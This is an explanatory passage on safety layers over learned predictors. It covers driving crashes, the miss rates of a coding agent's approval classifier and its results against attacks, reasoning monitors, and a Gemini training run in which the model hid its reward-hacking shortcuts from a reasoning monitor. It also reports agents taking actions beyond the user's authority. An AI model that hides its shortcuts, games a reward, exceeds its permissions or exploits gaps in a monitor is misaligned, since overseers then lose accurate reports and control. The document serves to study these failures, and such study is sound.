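The race-car experiment of Borquez and Fisac included a filter that becomes more cautious when the agent seems less reliable. The filter calculates the clearance h that the car could keep by braking immediately, and requires

h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

so γ is the largest share of the clearance that the car may use up in one step. With 1 metre of clearance, the cautious setting of γ = 0.08 requires at least 0.92 metres at the next step, and the permissive setting of γ = 0.55 requires 0.45. The new filter moves between these settings according to how closely the current sensor readings resemble the agent's training data.

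| Filter | Crashes, normal grip | Lap time | Crashes, low grip | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 of 60 | 23.6 s | 60 of 60 | – |
| Cautious | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The adjusted filter was as safe as the cautious one and, under normal grip, about as fast as the permissive one. Borquez and Fisac had predicted this result, provided that the agent is more likely to act unsafely when its confidence is low and that its confidence is low wherever the filter's model is wrong.

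The data are consistent with the second condition but hardly test it, because the confidence measure cannot detect grip. Confidence fell at sharp corners because the agent had trained on tracks with gentle ones, and sharp corners were also where low grip made the filter's model wrong. A stronger test would put a slippery patch on a familiar bend. Confidence would probably stay high there, and the filter would stay close to the permissive setting that led to ten crashes. Borquez and Fisac call their results preliminary.

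### From test results to a worst case

If the laps were independent and future laps are of the same kind, 60 laps without a crash rule out only crash rates above 4.9% per lap, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 laps without a crash, and the result would still apply only to similar tracks, the same agent and the same levels of grip.

Tests like these can measure typical performance losses, such as a 1% increase in cache misses or a 5-point fall in completed tasks. A single failure can also disprove a general claim, as the failure in the slippery zone disproved the idea that networks disagree whenever they are wrong. But a finite set of tests may not include the input that produces the worst case. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii found bad cases for prediction-following caching by analysing the rule, whereas tests on the 13 programs showed no sign of an unlimited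 ratio.

In robot tests, researchers also can't compare each risk estimate with the exact probability of harm, as they could in the exploding-bandit game, because nobody can calculate that probability for a robot arm beside a vase. No agent in these robot studies kept learning while a filter overrode it, so the tests could not show whether an agent would learn to exploit the filter's mistakes.

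## Evidence from systems in use

Systems in everyday use receive inputs that no researcher chose, and their users and agents can react to what a safety layer does. Few of these systems satisfy the conditions of the theorems. The condition that most visibly fails is that the fallback is safe wherever it takes over.

### Cloud and caching systems

Zhao and colleagues examined eight systems, or classes of system, that act on learned predictions. None of them has its own consistency and robustness guarantee. The table shows what limits the damage from a wrong prediction in six of them.

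| System | What it predicts | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| LRB, Parrot | which cached item to drop | nothing proved, unless Guard is added |
| PGM-index | where an item lies in a sorted list | a certified largest error |
| Decima | the best order for jobs on a cluster | nothing proved |
| Autopilot | the computing resources a job needs | limits on the settings, gradual changes |
| Bao | which hints will speed up a database query | a restricted choice of plans |

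An operator who adds Guard to LRB or Parrot gets a proven cap on the competitive ratio. But the cap assumes that requests don't depend on what the cache has dropped, and in a live service they may. For instance, if a miss slows a web page down, some users will reload it.

The PGM-index instead limits how wrong a prediction can be. Its builders know the whole list in advance, so they can fit the model until no predicted position is wrong by more than a chosen number of places. If that number is 100, the item must lie among 201 positions, and a binary search finds it in at most 8 steps, compared with up to 30 for a search of a billion items without a prediction. PROP's consistency theorem requires this kind of bound on the largest error over all inputs, but developers can hardly ever establish one for an agent. The PGM-index's bound stops applying if the list changes and nobody refits the model.

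Autopilot, which Google uses to set the memory and processor time of jobs in its data centres, has only operational safeguards. Making changes gradually limits the harm from one bad prediction but not from repeated ones. For example, if a job's memory can fall by at most 10% per step and the predictor keeps recommending too little, the job could have less than a tenth of its original memory after 22 steps. The rent-or-buy rule of Kumar and colleagues also confines the predictor to a window, but a proof relates the limits of that window to the optimal cost. Zhao and colleagues found no such theorem for Autopilot, and they warn that monitoring a system's costs or running a baseline alongside it does not give it a competitive ratio.

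Operators often test a new predictor in shadow mode, where it makes recommendations that nobody acts on. Zhao and colleagues note that such a trial can test the predictor's speed and the actions it proposes. If later states depend on those actions, the operator needs further assumptions to judge the predictor's performance.

### The Uber crash of 2018

On March 18, 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed a woman walking across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the road was dry and lit, and the car was on its second loop of an established test route.

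The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive's report on the investigation. But the software made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a pedestrian or "other", so it could not predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Even then the car did not brake. Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression" to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the feature delayed any planned braking for a full second while the car alerted the safety driver and handed over control. The driver began braking after the collision.

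A rough calculation shows how much a one-second delay in braking can matter. In this example, which uses illustrative figures rather than Uber's, a car is travelling at 40 mph and its brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second. If it starts braking when it is 1.2 seconds from a pedestrian, it hits her at about 10 mph, compared with about 37 mph if it starts one second later.

A filter that checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe has to account for how the fallback really operates. If the fallback brakes after a one-second delay, engineers have to include that second in the safety margin, so at 40 mph the filter must intervene about 18 metres sooner. In the Uber car, the first response to an emergency was in effect left to a human driver, whose reaction time nobody had guaranteed.

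### The Cruise crash of 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her too. The engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes and found that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and its response to a side impact was to pull over.

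According to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*, a Cruise robotaxi stopped after one of its wheels ran over a pedestrian, and it could have stayed there. Instead it drove on for about 6 metres at 12.4 km/h, dragging her underneath. She survived with injuries. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* traces the decision to drive on to errors about the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her, and the car's own position.

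Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that the pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

Pulling over is sensible after a minor side collision and dangerous with a person under the car. The robotaxi thus had at least two fallbacks, pulling over and staying put, and it chose between them with the same perception software that had just failed. Most of the theorems treat the fallback's guarantee as independent of the predictor. When the predictor selects the fallback, the guarantee has an extra term:

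P(harm) ≤ P(the software misreads the situation) + P(the right fallback fails)

Suppose a correctly chosen manoeuvre fails once in 10,000 collisions, but the software misreads one collision in 20. The bound on the failure rate per collision is then about 5%, and improving the manoeuvre hardly changes it. Both rates have to come from collisions, which are rare in driving data, not from ordinary traffic.

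A theorem that requires a safe fallback in every state the system reaches also applies to states reached only through an accident. Zhao and colleagues stress that a fallback needs its own proof, and that a safety mechanism can act only while the signal it needs is available and the action is still reversible.

### Crashes without a denominator

Neither crash shows how often such failures happen. Smart Cities Dive reports that Uber's cars had 37 crashes in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and were the striking vehicle in only two. Thirty-seven crashes could be a good record or a bad one, depending on how far the cars drove.

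Investigations also concentrate on failures. Action suppression may have prevented many needless emergency stops, perhaps some with another car close behind, but these would not appear in crash reports. The delay was disastrous in Tempe, but crash reports can't show whether it did more harm than good overall.

Companies also select what they disclose. Electrek reports that more than 100 Cruise employees knew the full facts before the company met officials the next day, yet Cruise did not mention the dragging and relied on the video to show it. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and its owner, GM, and that the firm's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. A safety layer that learned about harm from company records would inherit such omissions, and the Bayesian bound of Bengio and colleagues does not cover them.

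### Classifiers that approve a coding agent's actions

Developers of coding agents can measure missed dangers and false alarms directly. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, has an "auto mode" in which a language model decides whether an action may go ahead without a human. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the procedure:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead.
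2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them through version control.
3. For everything else, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision and blocks if in doubt.
4. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier reasons about the action at length and decides again.

| Test set | Type of error | Quick decision only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff sessions | false alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
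| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | missed dangers | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | missed dangers | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so sampling error alone means the true rate could lie anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The sample was also not random, since the actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. It therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

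To calculate the rate of harm from a miss rate, the operator also needs to know how often the agent attempts something dangerous. A 17% miss rate lets through about one dangerous action in every 59,000 actions if one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and about one in every 590 if one in 100 is. The operator can't estimate this frequency from the test sets, because Anthropic collected the dangerous actions separately.

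The agent might cause classifier errors by arguing for a dangerous action, so Anthropic shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions, without the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. In tests, adding that material made the classifier worse at recognising overreach. The classifier missed the least overreach when it saw only the agent's actions, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

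The agent can also try again after a block. It receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer path, so its next proposal depends on the classifier's decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control passes to the user. If each of three attempts had an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 43%, so a limit on attempts matters as much as the miss rate. Refusing to act is also a better fallback here than in a car, because a command that doesn't run usually changes nothing.

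Auto mode did far worse in another study, which used 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios and is summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* It let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate ones. Some of the 142 never reached the classifier, but it missed 70% of those that did. The study does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were different. The miss rate could rise in the same way when an agent moves into less familiar work.

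### Comparison with human reviewers

Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several plans in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each did a coding task and approved or refused the agent's requests. Partway through, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

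The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is evidence from real people that reviewers tire, which *Oversight Has a Capacity* supported only with a model. But the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than an ordinary user.

The difference was smaller in real use. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves and may have based their choice on the work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, and a language model graded the harm.

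False alarms alone can cause frequent blocking, so frequent blocking does not prove that a classifier is useful. Anthropic cites a customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a block, as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block.

Two further tests used deliberate attacks. In the first, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The testers had developed the attacks against an older model, which made them an oblivious adversary in the terms of competitive analysis.

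In the second, the safety company Apollo Research showed Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then repeated a set that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Only the defender adapted, so the result does not show how the classifier would do against an attacker who responds to it.

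### Monitors that read reasoning or internal activity

A classifier that sees only actions can miss a harmful plan whose steps look harmless. Developers therefore also monitor the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but this reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

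Anthropic runs monitors in production that are built on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey and the interpretability team judge that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. A safety layer could still use such a monitor as an untrusted predictor, but a smoothness bound needs a measured error, which a general judgement of reliability does not provide.

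### A penalty that made a monitor less accurate

An accident at Google shows how an agent's training can change a monitor's error. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task properly) was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, but features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

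If a monitor caught every shortcut the model mentions and no others, the developer could see fewer alarms while the model took more shortcuts. For example, if the total number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126, the monitor would catch 89 at the start and 80 at the end. The number it missed would rise from 11 to 46.

Here the monitor's error depends on the model's behaviour. The monitor stays the same, but the penalty changes what the model writes, which is the monitor's only input. A developer who used the initial miss rate in a smoothness bound would understate the later error by a factor of more than three. A deterministic rule would keep its robustness cap only if the losses it counts include the shortcuts that the monitor missed.

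In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. But the evidence is limited to one small run that was not part of any production model. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and it cited this run as an example of why. A layer that only blocks actions puts less pressure on an agent than a training penalty does, unless the developer later trains the agent on the record of blocked actions.
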